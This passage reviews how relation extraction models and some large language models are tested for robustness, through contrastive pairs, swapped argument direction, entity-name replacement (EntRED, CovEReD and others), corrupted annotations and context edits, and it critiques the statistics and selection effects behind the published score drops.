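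The sentences that contain both true and false pairs would settle this, because the heuristic gives the same answer for every pair in such a sentence and so always gets at least one wrong. The share of these sentences in which a model classifies every pair correctly would directly measure whether it connects the event to the right entities, but Rosenman and colleagues report only accuracy over individual pairs.

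They also added the CRE pairs to TACRED's test set. SpanBERT's precision was 88.2% with the true pairs and 43.3% with the false pairs. This gap is less striking than it looks, because almost any model's precision would rise with the true pairs, which can't produce false positives, and fall with the false pairs, where every positive prediction is wrong. The question-answering version of ALBERT shows nearly as large a gap, 80.5% against 41.9%.

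### The model that picked the sentences

SpanBERT does worse than the other models on false pairs by more than 20 points, but CRE includes only sentences in which SpanBERT accepted at least two pairs. If just one of the candidate pairs is true, at least one of those acceptances is an error. Sentences in which SpanBERT accepted only the correct pair were left out, so 42.5% is probably too low an estimate of its accuracy on false pairs in ordinary text. Its 89.7% on true pairs is probably too high, because the selection also left out sentences in which SpanBERT missed the relation altogether.

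CRE therefore can't show that SpanBERT is a worse classifier than RoBERTa. RoBERTa might well have come last if it had been the seed model. Alt and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by excluding the four models they analysed from the group used to select the difficult examples.

The results for BERT, KnowBERT and RoBERTa are better evidence, since these models were not used to select the sentences. They wrongly accepted 35% to 37% of the false pairs, so SpanBERT is not the only model with this weakness. But these percentages don't estimate how often the models would make such errors on Wikipedia in general. SpanBERT, which had similar pre-training and the same fine-tuning data, had already made errors on these sentences, and similar models tend to share errors.

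### Asking a question instead

The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the text. To test them on CRE, Rosenman and colleagues turned each pair into two questions, one about each relation argument. For John, 1561 and date of birth, the questions would be "When was John born?" and "Who was born in 1561?" A model accepts the pair if it answers "1561" to the first question or "John" to the second. On Ed's sentence, it should reject the pair because the first question has no answer and the answer to the second is "Ed".

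The question-answering models were right on 71% to 79% of the false pairs, compared with 42.5% to 65.3% for the classifiers. Rosenman and colleagues concluded that training on questions makes models pay more attention to the link between an event and its arguments, but their figures support this only weakly. With BERT, switching from classification to question answering raised accuracy by 6.1 points on false pairs and lowered it by 7.1 on true ones, which could mean only that the model became less likely to answer yes. The gain with SpanBERT is much larger, but the selection of sentences put the SpanBERT classifier at a disadvantage. ALBERT has no classifier to compare with. The question-answering models were also much worse on TACRED itself, with F1 scores of 52.0 to 61.4, compared with 67.5 to 71.5 for the classifiers.

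Cohen, Rosenman and Goldberg (2020) provide better evidence in *Supervised Relation Classification as Two-way Span-Prediction*. They converted TACRED's training examples into questions and trained models on those, so the models had the same labels as the classifiers and only the form of the task changed.

| Model | True pairs | False pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classifier | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
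| BERT, trained on SQuAD | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| BERT, trained on TACRED questions | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| ALBERT, trained on SQuAD | 71.5 | 78.8 | 75.3 |
| ALBERT, trained on TACRED questions | 81.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 |

BERT trained on TACRED questions beat the classifier on both kinds of pair, so its gain can't come only from predicting a relation less often. Some of the gain may come from model size, because Cohen and colleagues used the large version of BERT, while the classifier appears to use the smaller one.

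Questions probably improve results because they let the model learn more from each annotated pair. Suppose the training data label only Ed and 1561. A classifier learns that the relation for this pair is date of birth, but it learns nothing about John. A model that has to answer "Who was born in 1561?" must select part of the sentence, and selecting John counts as an error, so the missing label for John and 1561 matters less.

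The wording of the questions helped too. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the question with an arbitrary symbol for each relation, BERT's accuracy on true pairs fell from 72.5% to 55.0%, while its accuracy on false pairs changed little. The method's drawback is that the model has to process the sentence twice for every relation that fits the entity types.

All these results are for models released between 2018 and 2020. Retraining the classifiers on half of CRE made them much better at rejecting false pairs in the other half. There appears to be no published test of a recent large language model on CRE.

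### Swapping the order of the arguments

CRE also contains pairs that differ only in order. Eight of its relations, including parent, child and spouse, hold between two entities of the same type. Each of the eight has exactly 600 pairs for its 100 sentences, or six per sentence, which is the number of ordered pairs that three entities form. For a relation like parent, half of these pairs are reversals of the other half. Rosenman and colleagues don't report accuracy on reversed pairs separately, and their question-answering test handles some of them badly. As printed, the two questions for the parent relation are about the subject's parents and the object's parents. Suppose John is Ed's parent and the pair is reversed, with John as the subject and Ed as the object. The second question becomes "Who are the parents of Ed?" The correct answer is John, so the method accepts a false pair. In the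 later paper, the second question is about the object's children instead.

In *Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the order of the entities alone. They used SemEval-2010 Task 8, a dataset of 10,717 sentences with nine relations, such as cause and effect, each of which can run in either direction. Each sentence marks a first and a second entity. Lyu and colleagues swapped the two marks in the test sentences without changing the words, so "first entity causes second" became "second entity causes first".

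They compared three classifiers built on BERT. One predicts from a single vector that summarises the sentence, another from the vectors at the two marked entities, and R-BERT from both. The last column is the share of sentences that the model got right both before and after the swap.

| Classifier | Original F1 | F1 after the swap | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, small BERT | 81.27 | 7.66 | 3.27% |
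| Summary vector, large BERT | 89.00 | 15.96 | 12.95% |
| Entity vectors, large BERT | 89.23 | 61.39 | 57.36% |
| R-BERT, large BERT | 89.13 | 62.11 | 59.21% |

The three large models score within a quarter of a point of one another on the original test but differ by up to 46 points after the swap. The small summary-vector model gave the same answer after the swap in 79% of the cases it had originally got right. It had predicted the relation from the sentence and made almost no use of which entity was which.

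Little in the training data required the model to use the marks. In SemEval, the first marked entity always comes before the second in the sentence, so a phrase such as "was caused by" is enough to determine the direction. The swapped test sentences have the marks in an order that never appeared in training, so the test partly measures how the models handle unfamiliar input. When Lyu and colleagues added swapped copies of the training sentences, the small model scored about 88 on both versions, so it could evidently use the marks once the training data required it.

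### Large language models and converse relations

Large language models also confuse the direction of relations. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025), which describes using a language model to create training data for relation extraction, names swapped subjects and objects as a common source of errors. The model's output was more accurate when it also described each relation in a sentence. The researchers then had the model check each relation against its description. If one relation failed, they discarded every relation of that type in the document.

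*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses ConvRe, a benchmark of 17 relations and 1,240 pairs of entities, to test whether models follow the direction of a relation. The converse of a relation is the same relation read backwards, as "child of" is the converse of "parent of". A ConvRe prompt first defines a relation, either in the usual way or backwards. A backwards definition might state that "(x, has part, y)" means that y has a part called x. The model then sees an expression such as "(?, has part, hilt)" and chooses between two English versions of it.

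With the usual definition, GPT-4 chose correctly 98.7% of the time. With the backwards definition, it chose correctly only 22.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have followed the ordinary meaning of "has part". When Qi and colleagues renamed the relation "relation R" and repeated the test on a subset of the pairs, accuracy under the backwards definition was 56.1%. With the original relation names, adding three worked examples, a warning about the order and step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy under the backwards definition to 93.0%. With the same help, GPT-4 reached only 52.7% on the opposite task, turning English into the relation format.

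ConvRe measures whether a model can follow a definition that contradicts normal usage. GPT-4 could fail it and still correctly work out who is whose child from an ordinary sentence. The "reversal curse" is a different problem, which affects the recall of facts learned in training. A model that has learned "A is the father of B" may be unable to answer "Who is the father of B?" *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) examines whether the cause is the order of the names or the meaning of words like "father" and "son". In relation classification, the model doesn't have to recall the fact because the sentence is in the prompt.

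### Five open models on inverse relations

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave language models real sentences and asked about the same pair in both directions. Their 5,457 sentences come from FewRel and TekGen, two datasets that use Wikidata relations. One sentence mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The model must name the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr" and, in a separate prompt, the relation "from Niels Bohr to Aage". It chooses from three options in random order: "child", "father" and an unrelated relation such as "followed by". In half of the tests, each option came with a short description from Wikidata.

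The table shows macro-F1 on the FewRel sentences with the original names. "Forward" means from the first entity in the dataset's record (the head) to the second (the tail), and "backward" means the reverse.

| Model | Forward | Backward | Forward, with descriptions | Backward, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
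| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 48.5 |

Efeoglu and Paschke found a significant difference between the directions on FewRel, where the average per relation pair was 35.0 forward and 54.1 backward, but no significant difference on TekGen with the original names (56.4 and 54.6). A difference may come from a bias toward certain labels rather than from misreading the order of the names, because the correct labels also differ by direction. A model that tends to answer "father" rather than "child" would do well in one direction and badly in the other, which could explain Llama's 24.7 and 67.3 without descriptions. Counting how often a model gets both directions of the same sentence right, as Lyu and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

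The scores near zero probably don't measure understanding. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. To score 0.9, Qwen2.5-7B must have chosen wrong options almost every time or answered in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Efeoglu and Paschke don't report how many answers the program failed to read. The same model scored 69.6 in the backward direction once the options included descriptions, which is hard to explain if it had no grasp of direction.

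The wording of the task could also have produced consistent wrong answers. In the example, the relation marked correct from Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", presumably because Aage is Niels's child. But the description of "child" is "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". If Aage is the subject, this would make Niels the child of Aage. Under Wikidata's convention, the answer should be "father". A model that followed the description would therefore lose points in both directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the descriptions raised eight of the ten scores in the table.

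### Labels from outside the sentence

Efeoglu and Paschke took the labels for both directions from Wikidata by looking up which relations connect the two entities, and dropped pairs with inconsistent directions. This verifies that a fact is in the database but not that the sentence states it. Strobl, Trabelsi and Zaïane (2022), in *FREDA*, a paper on a tool for annotating relations, give the example of a sentence saying that Melinda and Bill Gates began dating in 1987. An annotator who knows that they later married might label them as spouses, although the sentence doesn't say so. A label looked up in a database can be wrong for the same reason. A model that answers from memory may then be marked correct where a careful reader of the sentence would be marked wrong.

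Efeoglu and Paschke repeated the tests with other names to reduce the influence of memory. In one version, they used the anonymisation program Presidio to replace the entities with invented ones, and in another they replaced the names with "XXX" and "YYY". On FewRel, the average without descriptions was 42.5 with the original names, 39.6 with invented names and 37.7 with the placeholders, and these differences were statistically significant. On TekGen, the averages were 55.2, 55.0 and 52.8, and the differences were not significant at the 5% level.

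The invented names are a weak test because Presidio doesn't recognise every name. In the paper's example, it changes Niels Bohr to Devin Rodriguez but leaves Aage unchanged. Efeoglu and Paschke didn't count how many names Presidio left unchanged or check whether the new ones suited the sentence. For example, replacing a father's name with a woman's could make the correct label look wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B's backward score on FewRel with descriptions fell from 69.6 to 14.4 with invented names but only to 53.4 with placeholders. If familiarity with the entities explained the scores, placeholders should have lowered them at least as much as invented names did, because placeholders remove every name. Efeoglu and Paschke caution that the experiment is not direct evidence of memorisation. All five models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest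 models of 2026 handle direction.

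## Replacing the names and keeping the sentence

Researchers who test classifiers on TACRED usually choose replacement names more carefully than Presidio does. They use real names of the same type, so the edited sentence still makes sense and keeps its correct label. A classifier that gets the relation from the context should then give the same answer as before. Most classifiers score lower, by anywhere from under two F1 points to more than sixty, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers picked the new names.

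### EntRED

*EntRED* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the names of people and organisations in TACRED's test set, leaving dates, states, numbers of employees and the like unchanged. The original set's 15,509 examples share only 420 different subject names, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 examples. The replacements came from the names already in TACRED, plus 902,007 names of people and 24,933 names of organisations collected from Wikipedia.

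The replacement procedure, called ENTRE (or ERIC in one version of the paper), uses the names-only output from CoRE to choose the new names:

1. Mask the context and check which relation the model predicts from the names alone. If this is the correct label, the example has a shortcut and needs new names.
2. Draw a random name of the same type from the collection.
3. Check the names-only prediction again. If it is still the correct label, draw another name, up to 1,000 times.
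4. Put the new name into the sentence.

By this measure, the names indicated the correct label in more than 70% of TACRED's test examples. This figure is less striking if it includes examples labeled "no relation", which make up 78.6% of the test set.

The finished dataset, EntRED, has 12,419 examples and more than 25 times as many subject names as TACRED. LUKE's F1 was 72.7 on TACRED and 45.0 on EntRED, a relative drop of 38%. The paper's results table lists the drop as 44%, which is probably an error, since the other percentages in the table match their scores.

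CoRE raised LUKE's score on EntRED to 61.7, but EntRED favours names that lead to a wrong prediction when the model sees only the names, and CoRE subtracts that names-only prediction. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, later tested RoBERTa on EntRED and got 61.2 with CoRE, slightly below the 62.3 without it.

### Why repeated tries matter

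A loop that keeps trying new names until something goes wrong measures something different from a single random replacement. How different depends on how often the loop has to repeat. Wang, Hooi and colleagues estimate this for their own procedure. Suppose that $M$ of the $N$ possible name pairs still point to the correct label. They give the expected number of draws as $N/M$, which would be 42 if the pairs were spread evenly over TACRED's 42 labels. But a draw succeeds with probability $(N-M)/N$, so the expected number is

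$$\frac{N}{N-M} = \frac{42}{41} \approx 1.02$$

In the even case, the first draw nearly always passes. The loop rejects many more draws when the unreplaced argument suggests the relation by itself. Almost any person's name next to "Baptist" suggests a religion, so the procedure has to keep drawing until it finds an unusual name that doesn't.

The team's code repository, *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, also has a more aggressive loop. It runs against a chosen model for up to 200 rounds and re-edits the examples that the model still answers correctly. Each example therefore gets up to 200 chances to fail, and one failure is enough. If every replacement independently flips a correct answer with probability $p$, the share of answers lost after $T$ rounds is

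$$1-(1-p)^T$$

| Chance of a flip per replacement | 1 round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.24% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

If 99.76% of new names didn't change a model's answer, the model would still lose 38% of its correct answers in 200 rounds of replacement. This is as large as the relative fall in LUKE's F1 on EntRED, although F1 and the share of flipped answers are different measures.

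Real examples don't all have the same chance of a flip. Suppose instead that 62% of a model's answers never change, while the other 38% change with half of all names. A single random replacement would then flip 19% of the answers, and 38% would again flip at least once in 200 rounds. The two models get the same result after 200 rounds, even though this one often fails on new names and the first almost never does.

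Replacing the names once at random gives an average-case test, which estimates how well a classifier will do on names it hasn't seen. Repeating the replacement with many names turns this into a worst-case test, which shows whether any of the names tried changes the answer. The worst-case test is the right one if somebody might choose names to fool the system, but the average-case test is more informative for ordinary news text.

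### The same edit with smaller losses

Other groups have found much smaller drops. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary LUKE and RoBERTa models as baselines for their own training method. They replaced names in TACRED, REFinD (finance) and BioRED (biomedicine).

| Test set | Model | Original F1 | F1 with new names | Relative loss |
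|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntRED (Wang, Hooi and colleagues) | LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 | 38% |
| EntRED (Wang, Mo and colleagues) | RoBERTa | 71.1 | 62.3 | 12% |
| TACRED (Mensah and colleagues) | LUKE-Large | 71.1 | 63.8 | 10% |
| TACRED (Mensah and colleagues) | RoBERTa-Large | 70.8 | 61.5 | 13% |
| REFinD (Mensah and colleagues) | LUKE-Large | 75.0 | 73.4 | 2% |
| REFinD (Mensah and colleagues) | RoBERTa-Large | 75.1 | 72.7 | 3% |
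| BioRED (Mensah and colleagues) | LUKE-Large | 56.9 | 51.8 | 9% |
| BioRED (Mensah and colleagues) | RoBERTa-Large | 57.7 | 47.9 | 17% |

Mensah and colleagues write that they followed the approach of Wang, Hooi and colleagues, with names from Wikipedia. They don't say how many times they replaced each name or whether they checked the new names against a model, so we can't tell whether the number of tries explains the gap between LUKE's 45.0 and 63.8.

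EntRED may also be especially hard for LUKE. Wang, Hooi and colleagues used LUKE to analyze shortcuts, and if they also used it to choose the new names, the names would mislead LUKE in particular. SpanBERT was at a similar disadvantage on CRE. RoBERTa's modest loss on EntRED fits this explanation.

The form of the input could matter too. Mensah and colleagues, like Wang, Mo and colleagues, put punctuation marks around the two names to mark their positions. In the original EntRED experiment, a version of LUKE that receives each entity's type as well as its name fell only from 72.3 to 61.2, so changing how the input presents the entities can evidently remove more than half of the loss. Testing one LUKE model after a single random replacement and again after 200 rounds would isolate the effect of the loop, but none of these papers reports that comparison.

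LUKE's 45.0 is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar names in general. The other three results on TACRED sentences are all losses of 10% to 13%.

### Four kinds of replacement

In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) varied how well the new entity fits the sentence. They drew replacements at random from other TACRED sentences, without searching for names that fool a model. A "same-role" entity fills the same position in the same relation elsewhere in the data. A "same-type" entity comes from a sentence with a different relation. The remaining strategies insert a mask or an entity of the wrong type. Nolano and colleagues applied each strategy to the subject, the object or both, which gave 12 test sets.

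The table shows F1 with both entities replaced. The average covers seven classifiers, two of which are versions of the same model.

| Replacement | Example | LUKE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Same role | Michelangelo painted the Scream | 64.9 | 48.1 |
| Same type | Barack Obama painted the Balloon Girl | 57.3 | 39.2 |
| Wrong type | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 31.7 | 16.0 |
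| Mask | (mask) painted the (mask) | 27.7 | 14.5 |

The paper's headline figure is an average loss of 48.5% across all 12 sets. This is slightly too high, because SpanBERT's average is listed as 26.1 when its 12 scores average 35.0. The corrected loss is about 47%.

Half of the 12 sets use masks or entities of the wrong type. F1 averages about 25 on those six sets, a loss of 64%, and about 48 on the six sets with same-role or same-type names, a loss of 30%. LUKE lost only 11% on the second group, close to its loss in the test by Mensah and colleagues. SuRE, a classifier that treats relation extraction as summarisation, fell from 74.8 to 28.9 with same-role names, so models with similar scores on the original test can differ greatly once the names are replaced.

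Even the 30% loss may not be entirely due to the new names. Nolano and colleagues could edit only the 6,277 of 15,509 examples in which both entities have a Wikidata entry. They compare scores on the edited examples with scores on the full original test set. If those 6,277 examples were already harder than the rest, some of the loss would have appeared without any edit. The models' scores on the same examples before editing would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

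### When the new entity has the wrong type

Replacing an entity with one of the wrong type can change the meaning of the words around it. Leonardo created the Mona Lisa by painting it, but "Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall" most naturally means that Stratolaunch, an aerospace company, put paint on the wall. Nolano and colleagues still expect a robust model to keep its answer after such a replacement, because the surrounding words are the same.

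TACRED's labels also include entity types. If a sentence says Ed was born in Stratolaunch, a company, then Stratolaunch can't be his city of birth, so "no relation" is a defensible answer, and the models often gave it. A classifier called TYP-Marker overpredicted "no relation" by 11.6% with same-role names and by 28.1% with two entities of the wrong type.

The researchers considered whether an edit could change the correct label. For example, replacing the country with a city in "He lives in Italy" turns a country of residence into a city of residence. For the relations they checked, this kind of change affected between 1% and 7% of the edited sentences, and models seldom switched to the neighbouring relation. However, they checked only for changes from one relation to another, not for edits that make "no relation" the best answer, which are probably much more common.

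One model scored zero on all three masked sets. It uses rules about which entity types each relation allows, and a masked entity has no type, so the rules may have excluded every relation before the model used the sentence.

Replacing the object lowered the models' scores by an average of 9.67 points more than replacing the subject did. This makes sense in TACRED, where the subject is always a person or an organisation but the object can be many other things, such as a city or a religion. The object's type therefore narrows down the relation more than the subject's type does.

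Nolano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models rely on the names themselves rather than on entity types. They checked how often the predicted relation was one that the new pair of types allows, and for real entities this was at most 50% of the time. But they appear to count "no relation" as a violation whenever the two types could have had some relation. In one example, shares in Fidelity Investments are "held by the NASA", and nearly all the models predicted "no relation", which is compatible with any two types. Types also seem to matter a good deal in their own results, where the average F1 was 39.2 when both new names were of the same type as the originals and 16.0 when both were of the wrong type.

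### Renaming everyone in a document

In document-level relation extraction, a model has to find all the relations among the entities in a text, including relations that no single sentence states. The usual benchmark is DocRED, a set of Wikipedia passages with an average of 19.5 entities each. Re-DocRED is a revision that adds many missing labels. Renaming entities is harder here because one entity may appear several times under different names and take part in several relations.

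Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, built renamed versions of both datasets. They linked each entity to Wikidata to find its exact type, such as "boy band" or "record label", then chose a random replacement of that type with at least as many alternative names. A document that mentions both "Sony Music" and "Sony" might have "Matador Records" and "Matador" instead. They made five random versions of every test document and changed over 92% of the entities, without using a model to choose the replacements.

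The best model's F1 fell from 79.3 on Re-DocRED to 57.0 on the renamed documents, a relative drop of 28% in an average-case test. Nearly all of the loss was in recall. For a BERT version of the same model, precision fell from 84.6 to 81.5 and recall from 65.5 to 37.3. The model rarely predicted false relations between the new entities, but it missed many relations that it had found before. The drop was about twice as large for relations that cross sentence boundaries as for those within a sentence.

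GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with three worked examples, fell from 32.4 to 23.1. Its relative loss is about the same as the best fine-tuned model's, but its score was low to begin with, and Meng and colleagues could afford to test it on only a fifth of the documents.

The new names are also more obscure than the old ones. The median entity took part in 81 Wikidata relations before the change and 13 after it. The share of names that also occur in the training data fell from 27.3% to 6.9%. A model could therefore do worse because the new names are rare, even if it would do well with different famous names. This difficulty is realistic for someone who wants to extract facts about little-known people, but it means the 28% loss combines the effect of changing a name with the effect of using a rarer one.

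### CovEReD

Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, took replacement names from other documents in Re-DocRED. Their method, CovEReD, looks for names that would be plausible in the original's place. A replacement must have the same type as the original and fill the same position in at least one of the same relations. The 16 words on either side of it must also resemble those around the original, as measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

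The candidate's name should be neither too similar to the original nor too different from it. "U.S." would be a poor replacement for "United States" because both names refer to the same entity. CovEReD picks at random from the three best candidates, replaces every mention, and continues through the document. It keeps only versions in which the edits affect at least 70% of the relations.

Modarressi and colleagues measured consistency, which is the share of the relations a model extracted correctly from the original document that it also extracted from the edited one. A RoBERTa-large model trained on unedited documents had an F1 of 78.0 on the original test set and a consistency of 68.6%. In a document about the album *The Eminem Show*, it correctly linked the song "Cleanin' Out My Closet" to the album. In the edited version, *London Calling* includes the single "The Ultimate Collection",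 and the model missed that link.

The paper attributes the loss of 31.4% of relations to biases about entities and facts, but a relation also counts as lost if the edit made its label wrong. Modarressi and colleagues checked 50 edited relations by hand and found that the new text clearly supported 45 of them. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If it is 90%, even a perfect reader would have a consistency of only about 90%, and roughly 21 of the 31 points would be attributable to the model. The share of wrong labels may be somewhat higher, since the check excluded relations whose original labels were already wrong.

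The paper's examples include both good and bad edits. One edited text says that the owners of the fast-food chain Cheeseburger in Paradise "sold the business to Orange S.A." The model failed to extract who owned the chain, which is a clear error. Another text places a railway station "in Alabama, Los Angeles, Costa Mesa" and mentions stores that burned in "the 1965 French Revolution". The expected answer is that 103rd Street is in Costa Mesa. The original said "Watts, Los Angeles, California", an order that makes sense to anyone who knows that Los Angeles is in California. A careful reader of the edited version might well decline to draw any conclusion.

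This problem could also explain part of what Meng and colleagues found, which was that renaming lowered recall but not precision. Annotators based some labels in these datasets on what they knew rather than on what the text states. If a passage mentions Lyon and France without connecting them, an annotator may still record that Lyon is in France. If the names are then randomly replaced with, say, Leeds and Peru, nothing supports the label any more, and a model that correctly leaves it out loses recall but not precision. However, a model that relied on memorised facts would produce the same pattern.

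### Damaging the entity annotations

Document-level models also depend on being told which words refer to which entity. In *Rethinking Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) corrupted these annotations without changing the text. They altered half the mentions of every entity that had more than one, in one of three ways: deleting the annotation, shifting its boundaries (marking only "Civil War" in "Spanish Civil War", for instance), or assigning the mention to the wrong entity. A fourth attack combined all three. The scores below are F1 on DocRED.

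| Attack | BiLSTM | GAIN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.32 | 54.91 | 59.82 |
| Delete mentions | 42.55 | 48.17 | 47.34 |
| Shift boundaries | 39.04 | 41.82 | 41.45 |
| Assign to wrong entity | 37.21 | 32.34 | 25.86 |
| All three | 32.67 | 28.56 | 18.34 |

The BiLSTM is an older network that reads the text word by word, and GAIN builds a graph of the mentions. BERT was the best model with clean annotations and the worst under the combined attack. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because BERT needs the exact position of each mention to insert markers around it. Across DocRED and two biomedical datasets, the relative losses ranged from 7.93% to 85.51%.

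These attacks measure how much a model depends on correct annotations, not on names, so a large drop in performance doesn't mean the model ignores the context. Meng and colleagues object that damaging the annotations can make the labels invalid. For example, if half of the mentions of Ed now belong to the entity John, the question "when was John born?" concerns a mixture of two people, and neither birth date is a proper answer.

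The attacks do resemble real errors. When Li, Wang and colleagues ran existing software on DocRED's raw text, the best program for finding entities had an F1 of 63.5, and the best result for linking all of an entity's mentions to the right entry was 38.7. In practice, a relation extractor has to work with input of that quality.

### Does the correct label survive?

Name-replacement tests are scored on the assumption that the edited sentence keeps the label of the original. The assumption holds for many of the published errors. In one TACRED sentence, Arline Kercher is the mother of a murdered woman, also named Kercher. EntRED renames them Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, and LUKE changes its answer from "children" to "no relation". The two no longer share a surname, which was a useful hint, but one is still described as the other's mother, so "children" is still the correct label.

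Replacing other names removes evidence, as with "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw". New names can also add evidence. LUKE correctly found no relation in a sentence about a Zambian loan agreement, but predicted "members" after EntRED inserted "American Association of University Women, Willingboro Chapter". The prediction is wrong for the sentence, but the name does describe a local branch of a larger association.

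Replacing a name with another of the same broad type, such as "organisation", may change the correct label. REFinD, for example, has separate relations for working at a university and working at another kind of organisation. When Mensah and colleagues replaced an executive's employer with "Roosevelt Institute", one of their models answered that the executive worked for a university, but the expected label was the one for other organisations. The model was wrong, because the Roosevelt Institute is a think tank. If the new name had been "Roosevelt University", the same answer would have been right but still counted as an error. Exact Wikidata types, as in the renaming by Meng and colleagues, largely avoid this problem.

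Wrong annotations in the original data cause stranger results. Wang, Hooi and colleagues ran a program for recognising names on TACRED and checked by hand the cases where it disagreed with the dataset. More than 10% of the test examples had a wrong entity boundary or type. One sentence mentions "de Menil and his wife", and TACRED marks "his" as an organisation. Replacing "his" with another organisation could produce "de Menil and Toyota wife". EntRED leaves out the errors they found, but any that the program also made would have stayed in.

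Pronouns are hard to replace even with correct annotations. A name can't take the place of "his", and "he" has no entry in Wikidata, which is partly why Nolano and colleagues had to drop 60% of the test set. A classifier can't have memorised anything about a particular person from the word "he", so it had less opportunity to rely on names in the dropped examples. The drop in score on the remaining 40% therefore probably overstates how much names contribute to the usual TACRED score.

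A human baseline would deal with most of these doubts. People who haven't seen the originals could label a sample of edited sentences, and researchers could then score the models only where the people agree with the expected label. Srikanth and Rudinger did something similar for their edited premises. The EntRED paper and the paper by Nolano and colleagues report no human scores on edited sentences, so nobody knows how much of the models' drop in score a careful reader would share. The 50 relations from CovEReD are the closest thing to such a check. They suggest that the share is small but not negligible when the new names are carefully chosen, though it is surely larger for the Stratolaunch and Berlin Wall examples.

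### Sentences written for any name

Another solution is to write sentences that any name fits. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) uses such sentences to test 16 large language models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families. The models judge a single entity, not a relation between two. In one sentence, X announces an ambitious policy plan, but its "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The correct label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

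GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 such sentences for each task, and the team filled them with the names of countries, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. Across three languages and four kinds of prompt, this produced 1.9 billion data points. The models' predictions still shifted with the name. For example, they tended to favour Western and wealthier countries and to be more negative about arms and pharmaceutical companies. Larger models showed more bias, while instruction-tuned models (trained to follow users' requests) showed less.

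The study is much more recent than the tests on TACRED, but its scores don't translate into a loss of accuracy. For each sentence $s$ and entity $e$, Elbouanani and colleagues compute how favourable the model's prediction is and compare it with the average over all entities:

$$\delta(e, s) = \frac{\text{score}(e, s) - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the mean score for the sentence and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation across entities. Suppose one model's probability of "credible" varies between 1% and 2% depending on the country, and another's varies between 10% and 90%. Dividing by $\sigma_s$ can give both models equally large bias scores, although only the second changes its answer.

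## Changing the context and keeping the names

Context edits test directly what name replacement can't, which is whether a classifier's answer changes when the sentence states something else about the same two entities. Take the sentence "Ed founded Acme in 1998". In TACRED, its correct label is the founder relation. If "sued" replaces "founded", the correct label becomes "no relation", because TACRED has no relation for lawsuits. (Modarressi and colleagues also call their edited documents counterfactual, but those edits replace names.)

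A classifier that labels both sentences correctly must have used the context, since nothing else changed. If it answers "founder" both times, it ignored the edited word, but the two sentences don't show whether it relied on the names, their types or something else in the sentence. To isolate the effect of the names, a researcher needs the same two sentences with a second pair of names. The table uses one pair of names that suggests the founder relation and one that suggests no particular relation.

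| What decides the answer | Jobs founded Apple | Jobs sued Apple | Ed founded Acme | Ed sued Acme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context alone | founder | no relation | founder | no relation |
| Names alone | founder | founder | no relation | no relation |
| Either is enough | founder | founder | founder | no relation |
| Both are needed | founder | no relation | no relation | no relation |

If either the context or a familiar name is enough for the classifier to label someone a founder, it passes the context edit with Ed and Acme but fails it with Jobs and Apple. If it needs both, it passes the edit with Jobs and Apple but misses Ed, a real founder with an unfamiliar name.

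The difficulty of the test also depends on the new label. When the correct answer changes to "no relation", a classifier can pass just by detecting that "founded" is gone. Changing "founded" to "ran" is a stricter test because the correct label becomes TACRED's relation for top members and employees, which the classifier has to infer from the new word. "Ed never founded Acme" is also difficult, because the cue word is still there.

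### Five kinds of test on one classifier

Li and colleagues ran five kinds of test on a BERT classifier, using TACRED and Wiki80. Wiki80 has 56,000 sentences, divided equally among 80 relations.

- The randomisation tests replace a name with another of the same type, or replace words between the two names with similar words.
- The adversarial tests search for changes that make BERT fail. A method called PWWS tries synonyms and other names, starting with the words that matter most to the prediction. HotFlip changes individual letters.
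- The test for selection bias replaces frequent words with rarer ones.
- The test for semantic bias hides either the context or the names.
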